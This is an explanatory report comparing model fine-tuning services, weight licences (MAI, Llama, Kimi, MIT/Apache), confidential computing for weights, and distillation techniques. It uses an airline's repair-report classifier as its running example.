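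A customer should find out which version it can tune. Amazon began offering Claude tuning on Bedrock in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. The Claude model that the airline has been testing may therefore not be one it can tune there. The version also matters because its retirement date limits how long the tuning can last.

Amazon's Nova Forge, launched in December 2025, lets customers add their data earlier in training. A customer starts from a partly trained version of one of Amazon's Nova models and mixes its own data with Amazon's for the rest of the training. This could suit a company with a very large body of specialised text, such as decades of engineering records, but would be excessive for filing repair reports. The customer puts more work into the model but still can't move it off Amazon's cloud.

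### Services that tune open-weight models

A company that tunes an open-weight model for a customer could hand over the result, because the base model's weights are already public. Crusoe, a cloud company, does this. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, customers choose a model from a library that includes Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss, upload their data and train a LoRA adapter without renting a cluster. Crusoe returns the weights in a standard format called safetensors, and the customer can run them on Crusoe's machines or download them and run them anywhere.

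Crusoe advertises that "your data and weights stay yours". Microsoft makes a similar promise to buyers of Frontier Tuning, but Crusoe also lets customers take the weights file. If Crusoe raised its prices or closed the service, the airline could keep using its model elsewhere. OpenAI's published gpt-oss models are now the ones that an ordinary customer can most easily tune and keep.

Thinking Machines' Tinker service, launched in October 2025, trains adapters for open-weight models. The customer writes the training program, which can use supervised or reinforcement learning, and Tinker runs it on its own chips. Customers can also take the result away here, by downloading the trained adapter and combining it with a public copy of the base model.

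Other services also start from public models but keep the result in their own cloud. Snowflake's Cortex Training, now in public preview, has one of the widest selections of methods. It offers supervised and reinforcement learning, distillation and continued pretraining, and customers can train either adapters or all the weights. Supported model families include Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, Gemma and DeepSeek. Snowflake claims the service costs up to 61% less than competing services. It also lists keeping data, model weights and optimizer state within its managed environment as a benefit.

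That benefits a company worried about leaks, because the airline's fault history stays where its other data already is, under the same access controls. But the same sentence should concern a company that wants to be able to leave. It doesn't prove that Snowflake would refuse to export the weights, but it gives little reason to assume that Snowflake would agree.

Amazon's open-weight option is similar. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for two models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Customers can write their own graders and inspect intermediate versions of the model during training. When training finishes, they can call the model through Bedrock without a separate deployment step. The announcement does not mention a way to download the tuned model. An airline that tunes gpt-oss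 in Bedrock could therefore be unable to move it, while a competitor could tune a model from the same family at Crusoe and download the result.

So a customer can't assume it can keep its tuning just because the base model is open. An open base model does let it start again. If Bedrock dropped Qwen3-32B, the airline could download the base model and repeat the training with its own data and grader. OpenAI's customers couldn't do this with GPT-4.1. Prime Intellect's hosted reinforcement learning also works on open-weight models, including the Nemotron model in NVIDIA's demonstration, but a customer should still get Prime Intellect's export terms in writing before it spends months building an environment there.

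### What a usable file contains

Some services export only an adapter, while others merge it into the base model and export the full weights. To run an adapter exported alone, the airline must also keep a copy of the exact base version. It should download that copy on the day it trains, since a provider can take a public model down later. The base model's licence applies to both kinds of file.

The airline also needs the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the exact prompt format used in training. Both are simple to save but easily forgotten. If the prompt format is wrong, a model that worked well in the service can give much worse answers elsewhere.

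Snowflake keeps the optimizer state alongside the weights. This state is a record of recent updates that the training software uses to choose the next ones. The airline would need it to resume an interrupted training run exactly where it stopped, but not to run the model or start a new round of training.

The simplest check is to export an early version of the model, load it on a machine that the tuning service does not control, and compare its answers on a few hundred reports. The airline can do this within the first week, before it has much to lose. It should also keep its test reports and grader outside the service. OpenAI was due to shut its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, on 30 November 2026, six weeks before it withdraws the last tunable models.

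### The services compared

Where a cell gives a date, the terms are those of that date.

| Service | Models | Methods | Can the customer download the tuned weights? | What ends access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions, for active customers only | Supervised | No | New jobs end on 6 January 2027; tuned models stop on 14 January |
| OpenAI models on Azure | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview (May 2026) | Supervised; reinforcement on o4-mini and GPT-5 | No; copies stay within the customer's Azure tenant | Microsoft's date for each tuned model: 31 March 2027 for GPT-4o, 14 October 2027 for GPT-4.1 |
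| Claude on Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Supervised | No | Retirement of the base model or the service |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Selected Gemini models (May 2026) | Supervised | No | Retirement of the base model or the service |
| Nova Forge | Amazon's Nova models, including partly trained versions (December 2025) | Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | No | Amazon's decision to stop running the model |
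| Bedrock, open-weight option | Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b (February 2026) | Reinforcement | No download in the announced offer | Amazon's decision; the base model stays public |
| Snowflake Cortex Training | Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, Gemma, DeepSeek and others | Supervised, reinforcement, distillation, continued pretraining | Weights stay in Snowflake's environment | The end of the account or the service; the base model stays public |
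| Prime Intellect | Open-weight models, including Nemotron 3 Nano | Reinforcement | Settle in the contract | Depends on the export terms |
| Tinker | Open-weight models | Supervised and reinforcement, with adapters | Yes (October 2025) | The service can close, but a downloaded adapter still works with its base |
| Crusoe | Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, gpt-oss and others | Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | Yes | The service can close, but the downloaded weights still run |

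## Licences to hold a provider's weights

An airline that downloads its tuned model from Crusoe must still obey the base model's licence. Other sellers tell customers that the customers own their weights, even though those weights can run in only one cloud. An airline told it will "own the weights" should therefore ask whether it may copy them, move them to other machines, train them further, sell them, and keep them after the contract ends.

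Trade secret law protects weights only while their holder keeps them secret, so it doesn't cover weights that a provider has published. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. In the United States it covers only the work of human authors, and a training program, not a person, sets the numbers in a model. An ownership clause therefore matters mostly between the two companies that sign it, and may be of little use against anyone else who obtains a copy.

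A tuned model also combines the work of two companies. With a LoRA adapter, the airline's part is the small correction BA and the provider's part is the much larger matrix W₀. The airline could own the correction outright but have only a licence for the rest. Similarly, a translator can own the copyright in a translation of a novel and still need the novelist's permission to publish it.

### MAI Licensed Weights

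Microsoft announced MAI Licensed Weights on 17 November 2026 at Ignite, its annual conference. According to Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, customers can customise an advanced MAI model and run it in their own Azure account, but Microsoft does not publish the weights.

According to Microsoft AI, the licences will at first be available only through "Frontier Company engagements", and interested companies should contact their Microsoft account team. Microsoft AI's description gives no price or eligibility criteria, so companies have to ask the account team for both. A small airline, unlike a large one that already spends heavily on Azure, may have no account team to contact and will probably have to wait or use an open-weight model.

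It is also unclear which models a customer may train. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced two coding models, MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash, along with models for security, images and other uses. Most of the customers Microsoft quotes tuned Code 2 Flash. Woven by Toyota, which develops software for automated driving, trained it on past fixes for violations of MISRA, a coding standard for the car industry. Customers can also tune it for work other than coding. AT&T uses its version to analyse a 5G network, and another customer uses one to work out what callers want. The security model is less likely to be licensed, since The Indian Express reports that Microsoft is initially giving only a small group of customers access to it.

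These examples don't prove that any of the companies holds licensed weights. Microsoft AI presents them alongside Frontier Tuning, its tuning service, and doesn't say which contract each customer signed. It also doesn't say whether a licensee may update all the weights or only train an adapter. Someone with a readable copy of the weights could technically do either, but a contract or the software supplied with the weights could allow only one.

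The rule that licensed weights may run only in Azure comes from Dobler's report. It doesn't apply to every MAI model, because Microsoft also arranged for outside services such as Fireworks to host the models it launched in June. Microsoft AI's keynote *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) connected this wider distribution with the chance to "tune the weights directly yourself". An airline could therefore use one MAI model through Fireworks but have to keep its own tuned model in Azure.

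Microsoft has two obvious reasons for the restriction. Unpublished weights are easier to protect in data centres that Microsoft controls, and customers that can't leave Azure will keep paying for it. The Decoder made the second point about Microsoft's support for open-weight models, but it applies more strongly here, because a company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on another cloud.

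So a licensee may train and run the weights but may not move them out of Azure. It can presumably make copies inside Azure, since it would need them for backups and for running several servers. The information Microsoft has made public leaves large gaps about resale and what happens when the contract ends. If the licence lapses after three years, the airline might have to delete the model at once, or it might be able to keep running it in Azure for as long as it pays for the machines. The airline would want that answer in writing before it trains a model to file every repair report.

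### What Alaska Airlines and the Mayo Clinic own

Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, made a stronger claim about ownership at an investor event. According to MarketBeat, he said Microsoft's work with Alaska Airlines on a model for aircraft repair codes and maintenance information let the airline own the resulting weights as intellectual property. MarketBeat generated its summary automatically and doesn't quote him on this point, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

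That claim could fit with the Azure rule in at least three ways. Alaska Airlines could own only the changes that training made and license the MAI model underneath. It could own the complete tuned model but have promised to run it only in Azure. Or it could have negotiated a special contract that lets it take the model anywhere.

The third possibility is the least likely. A complete tuned model can do nearly everything the base model can, so if Alaska Airlines could take it anywhere, Microsoft would in effect have given away a copy of its unpublished base. Under either of the other two possibilities, "ownership" and "only in Azure" can both be true, but the airline can't take a working model to another cloud.

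Ownership of that kind could still let Alaska Airlines stop Microsoft from selling the tuned model to a competitor or using it to train other models. It could also make the model easier to transfer to a new parent company after a merger. An airline might care more about who else benefits from its archive than about where the model runs. But the contract has to grant these rights, and Althoff's remark as reported doesn't show that it does.

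The Mayo Clinic's position looks stronger. Suleyman announced that the clinic will own its healthcare model, which will also go to other organisations through Foundry. Microsoft has not described a similar plan for Alaska Airlines' model.

Even so, the only sales channel in the announcement belongs to Microsoft. Suleyman doesn't say whether Mayo could also offer the model through Amazon or Google, who would set the price, or how Mayo and Microsoft would split the income. The model is to run first in "Mayo Clinic's own environment", which could mean its own data centre or an account on Azure. If the model starts from an MAI base, Microsoft would have good reason to keep the rights to that base, because it will want to use the base for other customers.

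Mayo probably had more to bargain with than most customers do. Microsoft would struggle to get comparable patient data elsewhere, and many hospitals might buy a health model trained on it. An archive of repair reports written to one airline's own rules is useful mainly to that airline. A company with data like that shouldn't expect Mayo's terms just because Microsoft has offered them once.

### The plan to license MAI-Base-2

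Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to license the weights of a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, to trusted partners through Foundry. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Microsoft announced on 15 October that it had finished pretraining the model. Training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

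In October the model was still going through post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave usefully. Weights from before this stage give a company more freedom to shape the model, but without further training it mostly continues whatever text it receives. An airline that wanted to classify reports would have to train it a good deal to get a usable assistant. The Exame report doesn't specify whether Microsoft will license the weights from before or after post-training, or who counts as a trusted partner.

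For a model this large, hardware limits the customer almost as much as the contract does. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. A GB200 chip has roughly 190 gigabytes of memory, so the airline would need about 15 chips just to hold the weights, and more to serve many users. Full fine-tuning would need around 150 chips, and training an adapter would need far fewer. Few airlines have 150 such chips in their own data centre, so an airline would probably rent the machines even if the licence let it run the model anywhere. Being able to choose its cloud provider could still lower its bill.

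The scale of pretraining also explains why Microsoft doesn't want the weights to spread. By Exame's figures, pretraining used about 14.6 million chip-hours, and anyone with a leaked copy could skip it and go straight to tuning.

### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence has been non-exclusive since April 2026, so OpenAI can grant similar licences to other companies.

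This agreement gave Microsoft rights to some of the most capable models in the world, but The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* reports that the contract once barred Microsoft from pursuing frontier AI independently. The companies renegotiated in October 2025, and about six months later Microsoft released three models of its own for transcription, speech and images.

The old contract could also have ended early. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft negotiated to have an independent panel of experts decide whether AGI had been achieved, and extended its rights to models developed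 after AGI. A smaller customer is unlikely to have an AGI clause, but its contract may well let the provider end the agreement if the provider decides that some other condition has been met.

Exclusive rights to the models were separate from control over where they ran. Under an earlier joint statement from Microsoft and OpenAI, Azure had to host certain API calls to OpenAI models, even when they resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Microsoft, the licensee, had tied OpenAI to its cloud. According to HotHardware, the deal of 27 April 2026 ended that restriction, and OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud.

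Microsoft had unusual bargaining power. It had invested about $13.8 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and held a stake of roughly 27% after the October deal, and OpenAI had committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. Other large companies also negotiate private terms, as Apple did with Google over Gemini, but very few have as much bargaining power.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models don't pass to its customers. An airline that tunes GPT-4.1 on Azure can use the tuned model through an endpoint but doesn't get a file of its weights. Microsoft will probably be able to sell OpenAI models until 2032, but it will still switch off tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in October 2027.

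### Open-weight licences

Open-weight licences are public, so an airline can read the terms before it talks to a salesperson. The most permissive ones in common use are the MIT licence and Apache 2.0, which were originally written for ordinary software. Both let anyone copy, change, use and sell the material, including in commercial products.

The MIT licence essentially requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. DeepSeek released R1 under this licence, and Microsoft relied on it to tune R1 into MAI-DS-R1.

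Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. It also gives users an explicit licence to any patents the contributors hold on their contributions. A user who sues someone for patent infringement over the licensed work loses that patent licence. The copyright licence is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't use those words, but it has no end date and lawyers generally treat it as lasting. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the open-weight Qwen3 models use Apache 2.0.

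An airline that runs a model under either licence for its own staff has almost no conditions to meet. The conditions apply mainly when it passes the model on, for example by selling the tuned version to other airlines. Both licences also disclaim all warranties, so the airline can't expect compensation from the provider if the model misclassifies a hydraulic leak as a cabin lighting fault.

Models in the same family can have different licences. Most sizes of Qwen 2.5 came under Apache 2.0, but the version with three billion weights came under a research licence that doesn't allow commercial use. Shenfeld and colleagues used that version in their experiments on forgetting, so an airline that copied their choice of model for a commercial service would breach the licence. It can avoid this by checking the licence file of the exact version it downloads.

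Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 has many more conditions. A company that gives others the model, or a product that contains it, must display "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the licence. If it uses the model or its outputs to train another AI model that it distributes, that model's name must begin with "Llama". Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the model's release need separate permission, which Meta may refuse. A company that grows past 700 million later doesn't lose its rights.

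Under the Llama licence, as between Meta and the customer, the customer owns the modifications it makes and Meta keeps the original model. But Meta can end the licence if the customer breaches it, and the customer must then delete the model and stop using it. So an airline could own its tuning and still have no lawful way to run it. The claim that Alaska Airlines owns its weights could rest on a similar division of ownership, though with the extra restriction to Azure.

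Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, sets lighter conditions for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026 under the MIT licence with one addition. A commercial product or service that uses the model or anything derived from it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This wouldn't affect an airline's internal filing tool, which has no revenue and perhaps a few thousand users, but it would apply if the airline sold the tool to the rest of the industry and earned $25 million a month from it.

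### Cursor's Composer 2

The Kimi condition became controversial in March 2026, when Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. Cursor presented the model as its own and didn't mention a base model in the launch post. Soon afterwards, a developer examining Cursor's API traffic found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which suggested that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 further trained with reinforcement learning.

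Cursor confirmed this. Lee Robinson, who works there, said Composer 2 had started from an open base, which accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been a mistake. Cursor's technical report on the model, published within days, names Kimi K2.5 as the base.

The report describes two main stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large amount of data, with an emphasis on code, to deepen the model's knowledge of programming. It then used reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks, giving the model the same kinds of tools it has in Cursor's product. This training environment is a much larger version of the one the airline would build for its repair reports.

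If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computation for its own training as Moonshot had used to train the base. That is far more than most customers mean by fine-tuning, so calling Composer 2 merely a renamed Kimi would be misleading. However, the figure comes from Cursor, and nobody outside the two companies can easily check it.

The condition Moonshot added to the licence covers derivative works, however much of the training another company does itself. According to press reports, Cursor's annualised revenue was more than $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is over eight times the licence's revenue threshold. If the public licence was the only agreement that applied, Cursor should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its product, and naming the base model in a technical report wouldn't have been enough.

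Moonshot, however, publicly congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, which hosted the reinforcement learning and ran the model. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, including a duty to display a name. Since the companies haven't published the contract, there is no good basis for claiming that Cursor broke the licence. But Cursor's users didn't learn from the launch post which model they were using.

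A customer of a company like Cursor might care about that omission even if the provider of the base model doesn't. Some businesses have rules about Chinese models, and others want to know the licence of the base model in a product they depend on. A model name in an API response is weak protection, because the operator can change it. A buyer would do better to ask the seller to name the base model in the contract.

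### The contracts compared

The table gives the position under the terms made public so far. The Llama and Kimi terms are for the named versions only.

| Contract | Copy? | Move? | Retrain? | Resell? | Keep after the contract ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Licensed Weights | Presumably, inside Azure | No, as reported | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| Alaska Airlines' model | Not public | Probably not, if the Azure rule applies | Not public | Not public | Owns the weights, according to Althoff as reported; the right to run them is unclear |
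| Mayo Clinic's model | Not public | Runs first in Mayo's environment; other clouds not settled | Not public | Planned, through Foundry | Mayo is to own it; rights to any Microsoft base are unclear |
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the required notices | Yes; there is no end date |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with naming and use conditions | Yes, unless Meta ends the licence for a breach |
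| Kimi K2.5 licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; large products must display the name | Yes; there is no end date |

### Running weights that the customer cannot read

A contract can forbid an airline to copy a provider's weights, but once the airline has a readable file, the provider has to trust the airline and all its staff. Confidential computing is a technical alternative in which the airline receives encrypted weights and runs them on hardware that decrypts them only inside a protected area, which even the machine's owner can't normally look into.

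Suppose a provider lets the airline run a model this way on a server in the airline's own data centre.

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends the file. The airline can copy the file as often as it likes, but without the key it is useless.
2. The airline starts a server whose processor and AI chips have a protected mode, and loads software that the provider has approved.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that software, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. This process is called attestation.
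4. The provider's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved software. It then sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The server decrypts the weights there. Repair reports go in and labels come out, but the weights stay inside.

If an airline employee adds a command that saves the decrypted weights to disk, the software's hash changes and the key server won't send the key. The approved software can also include a training program, which lets the airline tune the model without being able to read its weights. The contract has to specify whether the finished adapter can leave the protected area or must stay encrypted with the model's weights.

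The method can protect the airline too. If the airline can inspect the approved software, it can check that the software doesn't send repair reports to the provider, and attestation confirms that the server is running that version. The airline may also connect the server only to the key server.

But encrypted weights also let the provider cut a customer off by no longer issuing keys, so the model won't load the next time the server restarts. If the customer had a readable file, the provider might have to go to court to enforce the licence. The provider can also refuse keys to any machine outside a chosen cloud, which would turn a rule like Microsoft's into a technical restriction. An airline considering such an offer should ask what happens to its keys if the provider withdraws the model or goes bankrupt.

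This already works with large models. Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres on Nvidia chips with confidential computing. Azure rents out machines with similar protection, but Microsoft AI doesn't mention them in its description of Licensed Weights, so the Azure rule may be enforced only by contract.

The protection depends on the chip's security, which researchers have broken. In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2025, they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge attestations, so a key server could have accepted an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack needs physical access to the server, which an airline has in its own data centre but not in Azure. This gives a cautious provider another reason to keep its weights in a cloud.

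Encryption also can't hide the model's answers from a paying customer. The airline could save those answers and train another model on them without seeing the original model's weights.

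## How distillation trains a smaller model from a larger one

The simplest form of distillation trains one model, the student, on saved answers from another, the teacher. How much the student can learn depends partly on how much of the teacher its developer can see. An ordinary API customer sees the final text and, with some models, the reasoning written before it. A company that runs the teacher itself can also read the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token and the internal values it calculated. Many providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a company may need permission as well as access.

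Suppose the airline has a large model that files repair reports well but needs a data centre to run. It also wants a small model that works on a mechanic's tablet in a hangar with no connection.

### Learning from the teacher's text

The airline could send the large model 100,000 old, unlabelled reports, save its answers, and fine-tune the small model on the reports and answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the teacher labels the reports instead of the staff. It works with any API, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and sometimes traits that nobody can see in the text.

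In 2023, several groups trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters scored the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitations closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the Tinker service, writes in *On-Policy Distillation* that a student model can learn its teacher's style and confidence without becoming as accurate.

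A student model can learn its teacher's style without learning its facts, because every answer shows the teacher's tone and layout, while a particular fact may appear in one answer out of thousands, or in none. The student could then write a fluent account of why a valve failed on an aircraft it has no information about. This is less of a problem when an airline uses the student for filing reports, because the airline can cover that whole task with examples.

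### Learning from the teacher's reasoning

A label such as "landing gear" gives the student the teacher's answer but not the reasoning behind it. If the teacher also writes that the fluid came from an actuator, that the actuator moves the landing gear, and that the house rule is to label reports by part rather than by fluid, the student can learn each step separately and then apply those steps to a report about a different part.

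In January 2025, DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples, most with reasoning written by its R1 model, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the Qwen student with seven billion weights scored 55.5% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and the one with 14 billion scored 69.7%.

In DeepSeek's paper on R1, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a base model of the same size, that model scored only 47.0%. For a small model, copying a strong teacher's reasoning worked much better than finding good reasoning by trial and error.

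R1's students clearly gained ability as well as style, but it is hard to say exactly why they did so much better than the imitations of 2023. They had the teacher's reasoning to learn from, far more examples and stronger base models. Maths also suits distillation, because a student can learn a way of solving equations from worked solutions. The warning about facts still applies, since a student can't work out what an unfamiliar fault code means by reasoning.

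More examples continue to help, but each further gain takes more of them than the last. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 maths and science prompts with answers from another reasoning model, and it reached 60% on AIME'24. The company estimates that another ten points would take about two million prompts.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The teacher's probabilities show how likely each alternative token was, which can't be seen from the text it generates. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the standard way to train a smaller model on those probabilities.

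A model first gives every token a score z, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. The student's loss, with both models at the same temperature, is

L = T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) = T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. That differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so it trains the student in the same way.

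Suppose only three tokens exist and the airline's student is filing the report about the leaking actuator. At T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability, then rescales the three to add up to 1. The pushes are the directions in which training moves the student's scores.

| | Landing gear | Hydraulics | Cabin lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
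| Push if the student sees only the token "landing gear" | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Push from the teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Push from the teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | +0.05 | +0.12 | −0.17 |

Training on the teacher's chosen token lowers the student's probabilities for both wrong answers equally, even though a hydraulic leak has more to do with hydraulics than with cabin lighting. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises hydraulics and lowers cabin lighting, so the student learns which wrong answer is more reasonable. That should help it with reports that do belong under hydraulics. The loss is about 0.037 at T = 1 and 0.16 at T = 2, where a divergence of 0.040 is multiplied by 4.

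The factor T² offsets the effect of raising the temperature, which shrinks the gradients from the teacher's probabilities by roughly the same factor. Without it, when the student also trains on correct labels, every change of temperature would change the balance between the labels and the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight.

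In a test on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at temperature T = 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had no protection against overfitting, and other methods of preventing it might have helped too.

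In a stranger test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers adjusted one number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. (They chose the adjustment that worked best on the test set, so the true figure is probably a little lower. Without it, the student recognised about 87%.)

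A customer that sees only text can recover some of this information by asking the same question repeatedly. If the teacher answered the actuator report 1,000 times at T = 1, about 90 of the answers would be "hydraulics" and 10 "cabin lighting". This works for a one-word label but gets expensive for long answers, because the probabilities depend on everything the teacher has already written.

Training on the teacher's probabilities requires either that both models use the same tokenizer or that extra software match up their tokens. A modern vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so developers often keep the probabilities of only the most likely few at each position. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL* explains that the result then depends on whether they keep the teacher's most likely tokens or the student's.

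### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student model trained on its teacher's text learns only to continue from what the teacher wrote. Later it has to continue from its own text, where an early mistake that the teacher would never make may lead to more and more errors. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on text it generates itself.

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
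3. Each token gets a score equal to ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

If the student generates the token "hydraulics" after giving it a probability of 0.6, and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the token's score is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. A token that the student gave 0.5 and the teacher would have given 0.8 scores about +0.47.

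Training on these scores reduces the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. Hinton's loss instead penalises a student heavily for giving little probability to something the teacher might well write. With the reverse version, a student can concentrate on one of the teacher's good answers and ignore the rest, which suits a small model that may not have the capacity to learn them all.

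In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model learns nothing from eight failed attempts at a report. In this kind of distillation, the teacher scores every token of a failed attempt. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives the lowest scores to the tokens where the student starts to go wrong. It hardly penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the earlier tokens.

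The company calls this reward "unhackable", meaning a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This avoids the loopholes of a badly written grader, but the student still learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher hasn't been given the airline's house rule, the student will learn to break it.

The strongest cost figures come from the Qwen team, whose results Thinking Machines Lab reproduces:

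| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab then tried something similar, starting from the Qwen3-8B-Base student that had reached 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that ordinary distillation on two million prompts would need, depending on whether generating the teacher's text is counted. It extrapolated the score for the larger job from a trend rather than running it. The ratio also seems to cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. If the first 400,000 prompts, which brought the student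 to 60%, are counted for both methods, the saving falls to a factor of about 3.4 to 4.4.

The company also reports a saving of 50 to 100 times, which needs similar care because it leaves out the training of the teacher. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model, which caught up in fewer than ten steps. The figure therefore shows how much a developer can save when copying a skill that another model has already learned.

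*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines Lab result as independent confirmation of Qwen's. Thinking Machines Lab worked separately from Qwen, but it sells the service it used. The same paper found that the method needs a teacher that reasons in a way compatible with the student's and has something new to teach it, so a higher-scoring teacher won't necessarily produce a better student. Thinking Machines Lab ended up using Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-weight model.

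In the experiment most useful to an ordinary company, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B as an assistant for its internal documents. The model initially scored 18% on questions about the documents and 85% on a test of following instructions. Training on the documents alone raised the first score to 43% but lowered the second to 45%, a bad case of forgetting. Mixing in general chat data gave 36% and 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general prompts, and the model recovered to 83% on instructions while scoring 41% on the documents. An airline could repair its own tuned model in the same way, using only a copy of the original model and a set of general prompts.

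The method needs a teacher that can score text it didn't generate. Any open-weight model can do that, but commercial APIs usually offer only the text the model generates, sometimes with a few probabilities. The student must also already produce roughly the right kind of answer, so developers usually start with ordinary distillation.

By 2026 on-policy distillation was common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or something close to it. LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source AI software, used it to train a Qwen3.5 model to reason as briefly as its teacher without losing performance. The training used no reward for correct answers. Long tasks remain difficult, and *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises research that found the token-by-token score brittle on them. One likely reason is that the teacher has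 to judge text unlike anything it would write.

### Learning from internal values

Between the prompt and the next-token probabilities, a model calculates long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A developer with access to the teacher's weights can train the student to reproduce some of them. If h is the teacher's list at one layer and g is the student's at a corresponding layer, a simple extra loss is

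‖Mg − h‖²

The student's list is usually shorter, so developers also train a matrix M that converts it to the teacher's length, and they can discard M afterwards. The extra loss guides the student's intermediate calculations as well as its final output, but it can also waste a small model's capacity on details that hardly affect the answer.

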